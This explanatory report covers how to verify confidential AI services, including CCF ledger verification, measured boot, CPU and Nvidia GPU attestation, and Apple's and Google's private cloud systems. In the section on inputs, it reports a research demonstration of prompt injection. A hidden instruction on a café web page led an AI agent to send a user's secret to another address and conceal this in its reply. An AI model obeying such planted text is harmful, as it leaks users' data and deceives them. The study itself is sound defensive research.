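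A correct description doesn't guarantee that the real program follows it, so the researchers also recorded what CCF did during tests and checked whether the description allowed each step. They call the combination "smart casual verification" because it is stricter than ordinary testing but less complete than a formal proof.

They found six serious bugs in the consensus protocol. Five threatened safety, meaning that nodes could have ended up with conflicting ledgers or lost committed entries. The sixth could have stopped the service permanently.

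One of the safety bugs affected elections during a change of nodes. For example, an update might add three nodes to the existing nodes A, B and C in one step. A new primary should then need a majority of the old three as well as a majority of all six, but CCF's code checked only for a majority of all six. If A and B hadn't yet received the update, they could elect A with two votes out of three, while C and the three new nodes elected C with four out of six. Both primaries could have the same view number and give the same ID to different entries.

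The model checker took 48 hours on a 128-core machine to find this bug. The bug had caused no harm because Microsoft's operators were adding and removing nodes one at a time. When one node is added to a group of three, any majority of the four includes at least two of the original three.

Another bug could make a backup delete entries that committed transactions depended on. Existing tests had already triggered it, but they didn't check for the right error. For a third bug, the developers' first fix passed every test but turned out months later to be wrong. Microsoft fixed all six bugs before they affected customers, though Howard and colleagues admit that luck played a part.

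Model checking also showed that a read can return out-of-date information if an old primary hasn't yet detected that it has been replaced. The developers had no plans to change this. Such reads should be rare, but a phone checking whether version 4.2 is still the latest could get the wrong answer.

This is good evidence that the protocol is much safer than it was. The model checker explored about 100 million states, compared with about 10,000 in the largest set of tests, but only with limits on the number of elections and requests. The verification covers only the protocols, so a bug in the registration checks or the TEE could still produce a false receipt. Nearly all the researchers worked at Microsoft.

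### How many entries a CCF ledger can handle

The Code Transparency Service, a 2023 prototype by Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, was a CCF application running on SGX. It could register 1,550 statements per second. A company that updated 10,000 services every week, with five signed statements per release, would need to register about one statement every 12 seconds.

In the same year, Howard, Alder and colleagues tested CCF with a much simpler application, which stored and retrieved messages of 20 characters. They measured these speeds on five nodes:

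| Application language | Hardware protection | Writes per second | Reads per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | SGX | 64,800 | 881,000 |
| C++ | None | 118,000 | 1,240,000 |
| JavaScript | SGX | 15,700 | 90,700 |
| JavaScript | None | 33,700 | 219,000 |

SGX reduced the writing speed by 45 per cent in C++ and 53 per cent in JavaScript. The Code Transparency Service was even slower, probably because it verified a signature and applied a policy for every statement.

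No newer public measurements of CCF's throughput appear to exist. CCF now also runs on AMD's SEV-SNP, which slowed programs by only 2 to 8 per cent in early benchmarks that Howard and colleagues cite. A ledger on current hardware may therefore be considerably faster, but even the 2023 prototype had far more capacity than the company in the example would need.

### Azure confidential ledger and Signing Transparency

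Microsoft sells CCF's protections as a managed service called Azure confidential ledger, and also uses the service to keep its own records of Azure hardware. Customers submit entries over the web, group them into collections and request receipts. Microsoft charges by the number of ledgers a customer uses and how long they are in use.

A related service, Azure Managed CCF, let customers run their own CCF applications. Microsoft is withdrawing it and recommends Azure confidential ledger as the replacement. A consortium that wants to write its own constitution can still run the open-source software itself.

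Signing Transparency uses the same platform to log software releases. It follows the SCITT steps described earlier, with a registration policy that checks whether the signer is allowed to publish for that product.

The service is generally available, but Microsoft says it covers only four of the company's own services: Microsoft Azure Attestation, which verifies TEE reports; Azure Key Vault Managed HSM, which protects customers' keys; Azure confidential ledger; and Signing Transparency itself. The security company IOActive assessed Signing Transparency in 2025.

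This coverage helps the health chatbot indirectly. The model provider might keep the key to its encrypted weights in Managed HSM and use Azure Attestation to check the server before releasing the key. It could then look for both services' releases in the public ledger. But the application provider can't register version 4.3 of the chatbot there, and the list doesn't include any AI models or GPU firmware.

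Microsoft says the receipts include "freshness proofs" that prevent rollback. The receipt profile by Birkholz and colleagues defines only an inclusion proof, so a relying party that uses the profile alone still needs recent evidence of which version is current.

### Choosing between three kinds of ledger

A company that needs a tamper-evident log can run it in TEEs, use a public log with independent witnesses, or write to a public blockchain. A blockchain is a ledger copied across many computers, which follow a protocol to agree on new entries without a central operator.

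| | Ledger in TEEs | Public log with witnesses | Public blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Can hide entries from the operator | Entries are public, but can be hashes | Entries are usually public, but can be hashes |
| Whom users must trust | The chip maker, the ledger's developers and a majority of the members | Enough of the witnesses | Those who control most of the network's computing power or staked money |
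| Availability | Fails if the operator or most nodes stop | Fails if the log or too many witnesses stop | No single company can easily stop it, but entries may be slow |
| Cost | Several TEE machines or a rented ledger | An ordinary server and some work by witnesses | A fee for each transaction |

A TEE ledger is the best choice when the entries are confidential and several companies want to share a cloud operator that none of them fully trusts. Conventional protocols that tolerate dishonest nodes typically require two-thirds of the nodes to be honest. Howard, Alder and colleagues point out that this is unrealistic in the cloud, where the parties don't all run their own nodes. If one operator controls every node, it can make them all dishonest. TEEs are meant to prevent this, but a flaw in one processor model may affect every node.

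A public log such as Sigstore's is better suited to software that anyone can download. Sigsum, an open design for logging signed hashes, relies on witnesses and lets users decide which ones they require, so nobody has to trust a chip maker to keep the log consistent. The chatbot's software approvals are meant to be public, so the extra assumptions of a TEE ledger would be hard to justify if enough independent witnesses are available.

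A public blockchain makes sense when the parties can't agree on an operator or witnesses, or when the record must outlast all the companies involved. It is a poor place for every build record, though. Bitcoin, for example, adds a new block of transactions only about every ten minutes. Publishing only the log's Merkle root reduces the cost. If a transaction cost, say, $2, publishing the root every hour would cost $17,520 a year, however many entries it covered, and publishing it once a day would cost $730.

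Combining the designs is worthwhile when the entries are private and an error in the log would have serious consequences. Witnesses could countersign the roots of a TEE ledger without reading its entries. An attacker who broke the TEEs and stole the signing key would then also need the witnesses' signatures to show one patient a different ledger. The CCF receipt profile doesn't define a consistency proof, so the witnesses would have to rebuild the tree from its leaf hashes. The hashes for 50,000 new entries a week come to only 1.6 megabytes.

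Publishing roots on a blockchain gives weaker protection, because the operator can publish the root of a false ledger too. It helps if the operator later restarts the ledger from an older copy, since anyone with a receipt for a missing entry can match it to a root that the operator published before the restart. Adding a second TEE ledger on the same processor model would add less security, because one hardware flaw could expose the keys of both.

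## Measuring a running machine and comparing it with known-good values

The ledger can prove that the application provider approved container image 90ab… for the health chatbot, but it can't show what the rented server is running. That evidence has to come from the server, starting with the first code it runs after power-on.

### Measured boot

A server starts in stages. Its firmware loads a bootloader, which loads the kernel, the core of the operating system. In a measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before running it and sends the hash to a register in a security chip such as a TPM. A small piece of code that nobody can change measures the firmware, since no earlier stage exists to do it.

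Software can't set the register to a value of its choice. It can only extend it, an operation that combines the old value with the new measurement:

- new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

H is a hash function. The register starts at zero and accumulates measurements until the machine restarts.

The two-digit hash from the Merkle tree example, which keeps the last two digits of 3 × left + 7 × right, can stand in for H. Suppose the approved firmware, bootloader and kernel have the measurements 24, 61 and 35:

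1. The firmware's measurement changes the register from 0 to 68, because 3 × 0 + 7 × 24 = 168.
2. The bootloader's measurement changes it to 31, because 3 × 68 + 7 × 61 = 631.
3. The kernel's measurement changes it to 38, because 3 × 31 + 7 × 35 = 338.

Changing a stage or running the stages in a different order gives a different result:

| Start-up | Measurements | Register after each stage |
|---|---|---|
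| Approved | 24, 61, 35 | 68, 31, 38 |
| Altered bootloader | 24, 63, 35 | 68, 45, 80 |
| Bootloader and kernel swapped | 24, 35, 61 | 68, 49, 74 |

An altered bootloader could report a false measurement of the kernel it loads, but it can't remove its own measurement, because the firmware recorded it before running the bootloader. To get from 45 back to the approved 38, the bootloader would have to report a kernel measurement of 29, since 3 × 45 + 7 × 29 = 338. With SHA-256, finding such a value is as impractical as forging a Merkle proof.

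A wrong final value doesn't show which stage changed, so the machine also keeps an event log of the individual measurements. Whoever checks the machine recalculates the final value from the log. If the result matches the value in the register, the log is accurate, and the unexpected entry is easy to find.

Measured boot records which version of the code ran at each stage but doesn't block any version. Secure boot instead checks a signature on each stage and refuses to run unsigned code, but it accepts any version that the vendor has signed.

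A confidential virtual machine needs its own measurement because the operator's hypervisor loads it. AMD's SEV-SNP hashes the virtual machine's initial memory to produce a launch measurement. *AMD SEV-SNP: A Confidential Computing Primer* (2026) describes an optional identity block that lets the customer commit to the expected measurement in advance. Intel's TDX takes a similar launch measurement and has registers that later stages can extend.

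### An attestation exchange

Suppose the cloud operator starts the chatbot on a new server with an AMD processor, and the model provider has to decide whether to release the key to its encrypted weights. The provider runs its own verifier, and the exchange goes like this:

1. The verifier sends the server a random challenge.
2. The program in the confidential virtual machine creates a pair of keys. It hashes the challenge together with the new public key and passes the result to the processor.
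3. The processor puts this hash in a report with the launch measurement, its firmware version and settings such as whether debugging is on. It signs the report with a key that the virtual machine and the hypervisor can't read.
4. The verifier checks the signature, follows the certificates to AMD's root key and confirms that AMD hasn't revoked any of them.
5. The verifier hashes the challenge and the public key itself. If the result matches the one in the report, the report is fresh and belongs to the program with that key.
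6. The verifier compares the launch measurement with the reference value.
7. The verifier applies the appraisal policy, the provider's rules about which results are acceptable.
8. If the server passes, the provider encrypts the key to the weights with the program's public key.

Without step 5, the operator could save a good report from one server and present it for another. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) tests this kind of replay using a TPM emulated in software. The verifier accepted a good report but rejected it when Sokolov replayed it against a new challenge. It also rejected a validly signed report with a different model measurement. When Sokolov paired the good report with a forged record of an AI agent's action, the verifier rejected that too, because the report contained a hash of the real record. The experiment shows that the checks work together,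 but it did not test whether they would survive an attack on real hardware. The model measurement was a stand-in hash, and no model was running.

Step 7 requires judgement. In this invented result, the model provider has also checked the GPU:

| Item | Reported | Provider's rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch measurement | 5b20… | 5b20… or c771… | Pass |
| CPU firmware's security version | 24 | At least 23 | Pass |
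| CPU debugging | Off | Off | Pass |
| GPU measurements | All match | All must match | Pass |
| GPU firmware version | 8.1 | At least 8.3 | Fail |

Every measurement matches its known-good value, but the provider withholds the key because the server runs a version older than 8.3, which fixed a flaw. A verifier that checked only the hashes would have accepted the server.

### How the CPU checks an Nvidia GPU

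The CPU's report doesn't cover the GPU, which has its own processors and firmware. Nvidia publishes little about how they work. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how they work on the H100 from Nvidia's open code, its patents, and intercepted traffic between its software and the GPU.

Each H100 has a secret identity key in its fuses. When the GPU starts, it verifies Nvidia's signature on its firmware. It then combines the identity key with measurements of the firmware to derive the key that signs its reports, so different firmware should produce a different signing key.

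The chatbot's confidential virtual machine checks the GPU as follows:

1. Nvidia's driver in the virtual machine sets up an encrypted session with the GPU.
2. A verifier program, also in the virtual machine, collects the GPU's chain of five certificates. It replaces the root certificate with its own copy, because a compromised driver could supply a false one.
3. The verifier asks Nvidia's revocation service whether the certificates are still good.
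4. The verifier requests a report with a fresh challenge and checks the GPU's signature on it.
5. The report identifies the driver version and the version of the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the card. The verifier downloads Nvidia's signed manifests of reference values for those two versions.
6. The verifier compares the report with the manifests. The report has 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration.
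7. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state.

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) says that Nvidia's software runs no computing jobs on the GPU until this check succeeds. Hopper is the GPU generation that includes the H100, and Blackwell is the generation after Hopper.

The "driver" manifest has a misleading name. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a programmer reports that the GPU still passed attestation with a modified kernel driver loaded. According to the reply, the manifest covers firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU. Nvidia's attestation doesn't check the driver itself.

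The driver negotiates the keys that protect all traffic with the GPU, so a malicious driver could leak them. The CPU-side measurement therefore has to cover the driver. If the driver is part of the measured virtual machine image, changing it changes the measurement. But if a script downloads the driver after start-up, the CPU and GPU reports could both be correct even though the driver is malicious.

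#### Who decides that a GPU has passed

Nvidia makes the GPU, signs its firmware and publishes the reference values. It also offers a remote service that compares those values with the GPU's report. A customer can run the comparison locally instead, as Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* explains, but the reference values still come from Nvidia, so local checking doesn't independently verify the firmware. Customers who use the remote service give Nvidia their IP addresses and the unique identities of their GPUs, according to Nvidia's privacy notice.

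The verifier reports individual results as well as an overall pass or fail. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists about 30 of them, including whether the challenge matched, whether secure boot was on and whether debugging was possible. The customer has to decide how to treat some of these results. For example, the verifier issues a warning if Nvidia has put a certificate on hold, and the customer's policy should state whether a GPU with this warning may receive secrets.

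The customer also has to combine the results for the CPU and the GPU. Intel describes using two independent verifiers, its own for the CPU and Nvidia's for the GPU. Neither checks the other's work, so a mistaken or dishonest verifier could still approve a bad component in its half of the machine.

If the two reports are separate, an attacker might combine a genuine CPU report from one server with a genuine GPU report from another. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that prevents this by binding the GPU report to the Intel report. The virtual machine first obtains Nvidia's report, then places it, with details about the machine, in the Intel report's user-data field, so that Intel's signature covers both. The binding is only as trustworthy as the program that collected the GPU report, so the verifier must also check that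 program's measurement.

### Servers with many GPUs and other devices

A large model may need several GPUs, which exchange data over fast links called NVLink. On Hopper servers, Nvidia's multi-GPU mode assigns all eight GPUs and the four switches between them to one confidential virtual machine. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that traffic between the CPU and the GPUs is encrypted, but traffic over NVLink is not. Parts of the model and the conversations can therefore pass through the switches in plain text, and Nvidia's attestation for this mode measures the switches as well as the GPUs.

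The chatbot's provider would have to check 13 sets of evidence for such a server: one for the CPU, eight for the GPUs and four for the switches. The GPUs alone would supply 512 measurement records. The provider would also have to check that the evidence comes from the devices wired together in the server. To help with this, the GPU results can include identifiers for the connections between GPUs and switches.

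Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink traffic in hardware. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that encrypts the links between the CPU and the GPUs and among the GPUs. The software for this arrived after the hardware. In another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user finds that NVLink doesn't appear in a confidential virtual machine with eight GPUs, and someone later confirms that systems with eight B200 GPUs work with driver version 590.

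Confidential mode slows models modestly. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports that it reduced the throughput of a 397-billion-parameter model on Blackwell hardware by 1.0 to 7.5 per cent, depending on prompt length and the number of simultaneous requests. The post's prominent figure of 98 per cent of normal performance is therefore close to the best case.

Nvidia's Vera Rubin system extends confidential computing to a whole rack of 72 GPUs. If each GPU's report still had 64 records, a rack would produce 4,608 records, not counting those from the CPUs and switches. Attestation can reveal a change to a measured component, but it doesn't prevent the change or cover unmeasured components, so Nvidia's statement that hardware attestation will "ensure the system is tamper-proof" is too strong.

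#### Network cards

Network cards usually stay outside the protected area. The virtual machine encrypts data before the card handles it, so a malicious card can drop or delay data but can't read it. GPUs currently receive data in a similar way, through a shared buffer that contains only encrypted data. Trusted I/O would remove the need for this buffer by letting an approved device access the virtual machine's protected memory directly. In AMD's version, SEV-TIO, the virtual machine retrieves a device's identity and configuration before deciding whether to trust it.

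Direct access makes the card's firmware part of the trusted computing base, so the customer needs reference values for it. Nvidia already publishes some. The IETF gives example entries from Nvidia's reference service for a ConnectX-7 network card and a switch, each tied to an exact firmware version. According to Nvidia's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, network device manifests follow a draft IETF format called CoRIM and may be signed or unsigned. A careful policy would reject unsigned manifests unless they came through another trusted channel.

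Trusted I/O was still incomplete in early 2026. Gu and colleagues note that in February Linux gained initial support for authenticating devices and encrypting their links, but version 590 of Nvidia's driver still used the shared buffers.

#### Management controllers

Most servers have a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets technicians remotely restart the machine, update its firmware and view its screen. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe the controller's power over the server as extreme and say that misuse could be catastrophic. In confidential mode, the GPU blocks the controller from accessing customers' data and lets it read only basic information about the card's health.

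The GPU's report covers the GPU's firmware but not the controller's, so a server with a compromised controller could still pass every GPU check. That controller could switch the chatbot off, and the customer depends on the CPU and GPU to keep the controller from accessing the conversations.

#### Other accelerator makers

AMD advertises signed firmware, a hardware-based identity and attestation for its Instinct MI350P GPU, which customers can pair with an AMD processor running SEV. To write a policy, a customer would also need to know which components the GPU measures and where to get the reference values, but a list of features doesn't include that information.

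Researchers have also designed confidential computing for other AI chips, including IPUs and NPUs. Gu and colleagues observe that the hardware of these chips is generally easier to change than that of an Nvidia GPU. The approach therefore isn't limited to one manufacturer, but a customer renting a server needs a product with published reference values.

### Where reference values come from

The best source for a reference value is a reproducible build from public source code, because anyone can calculate the measurement independently. *Transparency has value*, a blog post by deeglaze about confidential cloud services, gives two examples: the virtual firmware that Amazon's cloud puts in customers' virtual machines, and stage0, a small alternative from Google's open-source Project Oak.

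For closed firmware, the customer can compare the measured hash with a value the vendor has signed, as with Nvidia's manifests. A match shows that the firmware is the vendor's version, but nobody outside the company can check what that version does.

If the vendor publishes no known-good values, the customer's remaining option is to measure a machine that seems clean and use the result as the reference. This can reveal later changes, but if someone had already compromised the machine, the customer would be recording the compromised state as correct.

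The application has the same problem. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues built an AI service whose attestation covers the virtual machine image and a container policy with the image hashes and start-up commands (*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, 2026). The service provider publishes the expected measurements, but the paper leaves open how users can be sure that those measurements belong to well-behaved software. It suggests source code review or an independent assessment, and a transparency log for distributing the measurements. For the chatbot, entry 5 in the log could supply the approved image hash.

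#### Keeping up with updates

Cloud operators also change their firmware without asking customers. In deeglaze's example, BlackLotus, a 2023 security problem in the software that starts computers, forced operators to restart virtual machines with repaired firmware. Doing so without asking was probably faster than waiting for each customer to act. But a customer who runs an independent verifier then sees an unknown measurement, and can't tell an urgent repair from an attack until the operator publishes the new value. deeglaze wants operators to announce new firmware, with its source code and measurement, well before using it.

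The extend operation makes frequent updates harder to handle. Suppose the operator uses three acceptable versions each of the firmware, bootloader and kernel. These can produce 27 different register values. A verifier that uses the event log needs only nine reference hashes, three for each stage.

Accepting anything the vendor has signed would save the customer this work, but it can let through old versions with known flaws. Nvidia's procedure can have the same result, because the verifier downloads the manifest for whatever version the GPU reports. An old, flawed version can therefore match its own manifest, and it should fail only if Nvidia has revoked that manifest or the customer has set a minimum version. Nvidia lists software rollback among the threats its design addresses, but an operator can also keep running a flawed version by never installing the fix.

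Setting even a minimum version takes some care, because it can differ between GPU models. Nvidia's release notes for one Hopper mode list a minimum VBIOS version for the H100 and H200, another for the H20 and a third for the H800.

Security version numbers simplify the choice because the vendor raises them only for security repairs. This can hide important differences, as an example based on one from deeglaze shows:

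| Release | Security version | Contains the flaw | Rule: at least 1 | Rule: at least 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | No | Accept | Reject |
| 1.1 | 1 | Yes | Accept | Reject |
| 1.2 | 2 | No | Accept | Accept |

Version 1.1 introduced the flaw, so the first rule accepts a dangerous release and the second rejects a safe one. For a health chatbot, rejecting version 1.0 is the better mistake because it only forces an update, while accepting the dangerous release puts patients' privacy at risk. A list of exact approved versions would avoid both mistakes if someone keeps it current.

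### What a matching measurement leaves out

A measurement describes code as it was when the machine loaded it. If an attacker later exploits a memory error to take over the chatbot, the program behaves differently but the register keeps the old value, so repeating the attestation would give a new signature on the same measurement. Nvidia describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up. This is efficient, but it also misses changes that a new report would reveal, such as a GPU that restarted with different firmware.

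#### Files that the machine reads later

The launch measurement might cover the chat program but not the 140 gigabytes of model weights that the program later reads from disk. Someone could then replace the weights without changing the measurement. Sokolov points out that proving which model a machine is running requires measuring the model too, and that not every service does this.

In the simplest solution, the chat program hashes the weights and stops unless the result is the approved e35d…. The expected hash has to be part of the measured program or its measured settings, because otherwise an attacker could replace it together with the weights.

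Linux also has two general-purpose tools, both mentioned in the Nvidia forum thread as ways to protect the driver. The Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) can hash files as programs open them and extend a register with the results. The other, dm-verity, builds a Merkle tree over a read-only disk and checks each block when the machine reads it. The weights would occupy about 34 million blocks of 4,096 bytes, but the measured start-up settings would need to include only the root hash.

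#### Inputs that change what the program does

A reference list can't include users' questions or web pages, because they don't exist when the machine starts. Shiina and colleagues demonstrated the danger with an AI agent on an H100 in confidential mode. A test user gave the agent a secret and told it not to send it to anyone. Later, the user asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a hidden instruction to send the secret to another address without telling the user. The agent sent the secret and replied only with the opening hours.

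Attestation gave no warning of the leak because no one had changed the agent's code or model. Shiina and colleagues therefore made their agent record every outgoing message in a CCF ledger before sending it. The user could have found the leak in the ledger afterwards, though the ledger wouldn't have stopped it. Recording the messages made tasks only 0.44 per cent slower on a benchmark with frequent calls to outside services.

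#### Flaws in approved components

A security bulletin from AMD (2025) describes a flaw that could let an attacker who controls the hypervisor overwrite the memory of an SEV-SNP virtual machine. AMD rated the flaw low severity on one scale and medium on another. The chatbot's launch measurement would be the same on an affected processor as on a repaired one, so the verifier has to check the processor's model and firmware version to tell them apart.

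Gu and colleagues found design weaknesses in Nvidia's system on GPUs running genuine firmware. The driver sends commands to the GPU through shared memory, encrypting their contents but leaving most of the surrounding information readable, including the markers that show which command comes next. An attacker on the host could follow the driver's activity and possibly make the GPU repeat or skip commands. Gu and colleagues didn't show that this exposes a user's prompts. They reported their findings to Nvidia.

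Researchers scanned about 4.2 million positions in the H100's control area from the untrusted side. With confidential mode on, 1,042 positions still returned non-zero values. Nvidia hasn't documented most of the area, so outsiders can't tell whether these registers are harmless. Checking that all 64 measurement records match their known-good values wouldn't show whether they are, either.

### How far vendors have opened their firmware

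Reviewers can find such flaws more easily when they can read the code and connect it to the measurement. Vendors differ widely in how much of this they allow:

| Vendor | What outsiders can examine | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | Source code of the TDX module, with extensive documentation and reproducible builds | Reviewers still have to trust the processor beneath it |
| AMD | Source code of the SEV firmware | Little documentation |
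| Arm | Source code of its Trusted Firmware | Each chip maker builds its own version |
| Amazon | Reproducible virtual firmware and a published audit of Nitro | Outsiders can't confirm that the audited designs match the machines in use |
| Apple | Source code for important security components, and a virtual environment for testing the software | Much of the remaining source code is closed |
| Nvidia | Source code of the kernel drivers and the verification tools | GPU firmware and the main CUDA software are closed |

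*A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* assesses both Intel and AMD, and finds that AMD's SEV firmware lacks even basic documentation. Intel's TDX module is easier to check because a reviewer can read its source code, build it and compare the result with the version in use. AMD's source code is still useful, but a reviewer has to work out much of its purpose from the code.

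The proposed framework has three levels of openness. At the first, the vendor's own staff review the code and publish a signed approval of the finished program in a log. At the second, outside reviewers also receive the code, build it themselves and sign their findings. At the third, the code is public and anyone can contribute a signed review. Publishing the source code is not enough to reach the third level, which is sensible because code can be public without anyone competent having read it.

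The framework also reports a study of more than 800 non-experts, who were more comfortable sharing data as the level of openness rose. This is a good commercial reason for openness, but comfort is a poor measure of security, and the study found several common misconceptions about what openness guarantees. An extra minute of explanation at least halved how often these misconceptions occurred.

Cloud operators' virtual firmware needs the same treatment, because it runs inside the protected virtual machine. deeglaze argues that operators must either publish the firmware's source code or let customers supply their own firmware, and considers publication more urgent because many customers rent cloud services to avoid managing firmware. According to deeglaze, Google's changes for its cloud are difficult to release cleanly because they are buried under years of merged code.

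For the chatbot, Nvidia's closed firmware is the largest gap. The GPU handles the conversations and the model weights in plain text. The model provider can check that the firmware is exactly what Nvidia signed, but it can't hire an independent expert to read it unless Nvidia agrees.

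## Checking an AI service before sending it data

Just before it sends a question, the patient's app has to make a decision similar to the model provider's decision about whether to release its weights. The provider had its own verifier and a written policy, but the patient has only the app. The app should make every check automatically and send nothing if any check fails.

### What the phone receives and checks

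Suppose the patient opens the app on 20 March. The current version of the chatbot is 4.3, which the application provider registered on 12 March as entry 8 in the log. Its container image has the hash d41f….

1. The phone sends the server a random challenge. The server returns the public key for the encrypted connection, an attestation report, the container policy, the provider's signed statement and the receipt.
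2. The phone follows the report's signature through the chip maker's certificates to the root key. It also checks that the firmware is recent enough and that debugging is off.
3. The phone hashes the challenge together with the public key and compares the result with the value in the report.
4. The phone compares the launch measurement with its reference value. It then hashes the container policy, finds the same hash in the report, and reads in the policy that the machine may run only image d41f….
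5. The phone verifies the application provider's signature on the statement that approves image d41f… as health-chat 4.3.
6. The phone checks that the receipt leads to a root signed by the right log, and that the log issued the receipt within the last day.
7. The phone encrypts the question with the public key from step 3 and sends it.

The GPU and the model weights are missing from this list because the measured software can check them. In Shiina and colleagues' AI service, the container image holds the expected hashes of the model files, and the model server starts only after a program in the image has verified the GPU. The phone therefore needs only the image's hash, but it relies on the start-up code to do those checks correctly.

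Each check blocks a different attack:

| Check that the phone skips | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|
| Signature on the report | Run an ordinary server and write a false report with the approved hashes |
| Firmware version and debugging | Use a genuine processor with a known flaw, or read its memory in debugging mode |
| Public key in the report | Pass on a genuine report from an honest server, but receive the question on another machine |
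| Challenge | Reuse an old report after stealing the private key that belongs to it |
| Measurement and container policy | Run a program in a genuine TEE that forwards every conversation |
| Provider's signature | Register a program in the log under another name and have the phone accept it |
| Receipt | Give one patient a spying version that the provider signed under pressure |
| Date of the receipt | Keep running version 4.2 with its memory error |

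The public key check is easy to overlook because everything else in that attack is genuine. The approved chatbot is running in a TEE, but the patient's symptoms go to a different machine.

The challenge matters less when the phone compares the keys. An old report contains a public key whose matching private key should never have left the TEE, so replaying the report doesn't help an attacker unless they have since extracted that private key.

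It would also be worth having the patient's phone check for warnings about flaws and require a new receipt each day. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* proposes that reviewers who find a flaw publish a signed warning in the log, and that users' software check for these warnings periodically. An attacker who controls the patient's network could hide a warning by blocking access to the log. Daily receipts avoid this problem because the phone stops connecting if it can't get a new one.

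The phone could also check where the processor is. A report from an Intel TDX machine comes with a certificate containing an identifier for the processor, and Google publishes a registry of the identifiers in its data centres. According to Flashbots, one web request can show whether a report comes from a Google machine or from one that could be in someone's basement. The method works only for Google's machines, and the phone has to trust Google's registry.

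All of this depends on the app, which the application provider probably also writes. An update that removes step 6 for every patient is easier to notice than a change on one server, but someone outside the company still has to examine the update.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple designs both the phone and the service, and has built the log check into the encryption. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the phone encrypts the key that decrypts a request only for servers, called nodes, whose attested measurements match a software release in a public log. A node running unlogged software could receive the request but couldn't decrypt it. The phone also requires each node to have a certificate, which Apple issues after inspecting the hardware.

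The log contains measurements of all the code that runs on the nodes. Apple promises to publish each software image within 90 days of its entry in the log, or sooner if the relevant software updates come out first. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that list the releases, check that the log is consistent and download the images. A researcher whose Apple silicon Mac has at least 16 gigabytes of memory can then start a release in a virtual machine, send requests to a demonstration model and modify the software.

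This is much more than most cloud services offer, but the 90-day window is a weakness. During that time, phones can send data to a release when outsiders have seen only its hashes. Most of what researchers eventually get is compiled code, which is harder to read than source code, though Apple publishes the source of some security-critical parts. SecurityWeek's *Apple Opens Private Cloud Compute for Public Security Inspection* reports that these include the code on users' devices that enforces the log check, and that Apple pays between $50,000 and $1 million to people who find important flaws.

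Apple also plans for an attacker defeating a node's hardware protection. The compromised node would still pass every check on the phone, so Apple tries to stop the attacker from choosing whose requests reach it. A relay run by another company hides the phone's network address, and a single-use credential shows that the request is legitimate without identifying the user. The phone also encrypts each request for only a small group of nodes. If a service had 5,000 nodes and encrypted each request for 50 of them, an attacker who controlled one node could decrypt about 1 per cent of requests but could not choose whose.

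Apple extended the service to Google Cloud in June 2026 but kept control of the software, and its devices accept only releases that Apple has approved. Apple treats the host's firmware and operating system as part of the trusted computing base, even though a TEE is supposed to exclude them, so it applies the same publication rules to them. Google Cloud says the host software is open source and that the two companies developed it together. Applying these rules to the host software is a sensible precaution against flaws in the TEE, but few cloud customers could negotiate the same arrangement.

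The phone no longer checks every machine that handles a request. Apple's updated security guide describes nodes that validate other nodes' attestations on behalf of the user's device, according to a copy of its contents page on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' documents. An AI agent may use several nodes for one task, so this saves the phone a lot of work, but a flaw in one node's checking code could cause it to accept a node that should be rejected.

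### Google's and Meta's services

Google launched a comparable service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on Google's AI chips, called TPUs, for tasks such as summarising private messages. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) explains that the company publishes hashes of the server programs in a ledger before those programs handle any traffic.

The phone relies on that ledger much less than an Apple phone relies on Apple's log. The security company NCC Group reviewed the service for Google, and Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, describe how a phone decides to trust a server:

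1. The phone's software contains a fixed public key for the service.
2. Google's key store holds the matching private key. It decrypts data only for a server with a valid authorisation token.
3. Borg Prime, the system that manages all the programs in Google's network, issues the token after checking the server's attestation report.

The phone verifies that the server can use the right key, but relies on Google to have checked everything else. An attacker who compromised the key store, Borg Prime or the AI chips could get at the data, but Google manages each of them under separate procedures meant to stop any single insider from doing so. These measures protect patients well against a rogue administrator, but not against Google itself. Anderson and colleagues conclude that outsiders can't get at the data "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so", for example by issuing a false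 token to a server that copies conversations.

They consider this unavoidable because Google also designs the chips that process the data. That is true of the hardware, but it doesn't justify leaving the phone out of the software check. Apple designs its own chips too, and its phones still compare the measurements with a public log. To spy on users, Apple would have to tamper with the hardware or put the spying software on record, whereas Google could more simply issue a false token.

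NCC Group spent 100 person-days on the project, but the phone apps and the AMD-based TEE platform were outside its scope. The reviewers found gaps in the method for auditing the log. The method didn't explain how to tell whether a signing key was legitimate, so a signature made with an attacker's key could pass. The demonstration skipped the proof that an approval was in Sigstore's public log. Auditors also needed access to Google's internal systems, so only people Google had admitted could check whether somebody had compromised the service. Google said that future releases would let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

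Hiding users' network addresses also has limits. Google uses relays run by Cloudflare and Fastly, so neither the relay nor Google should be able to match a person with a question. But if only one person connects at a given moment, the timing reveals who asked the question. The size of an encrypted message can also help match a person with a question, because Google doesn't pad messages to disguise their size. Anderson and colleagues rated the timing problem a medium risk, and Google says the number of users creates enough noise to prevent the attack in practice.

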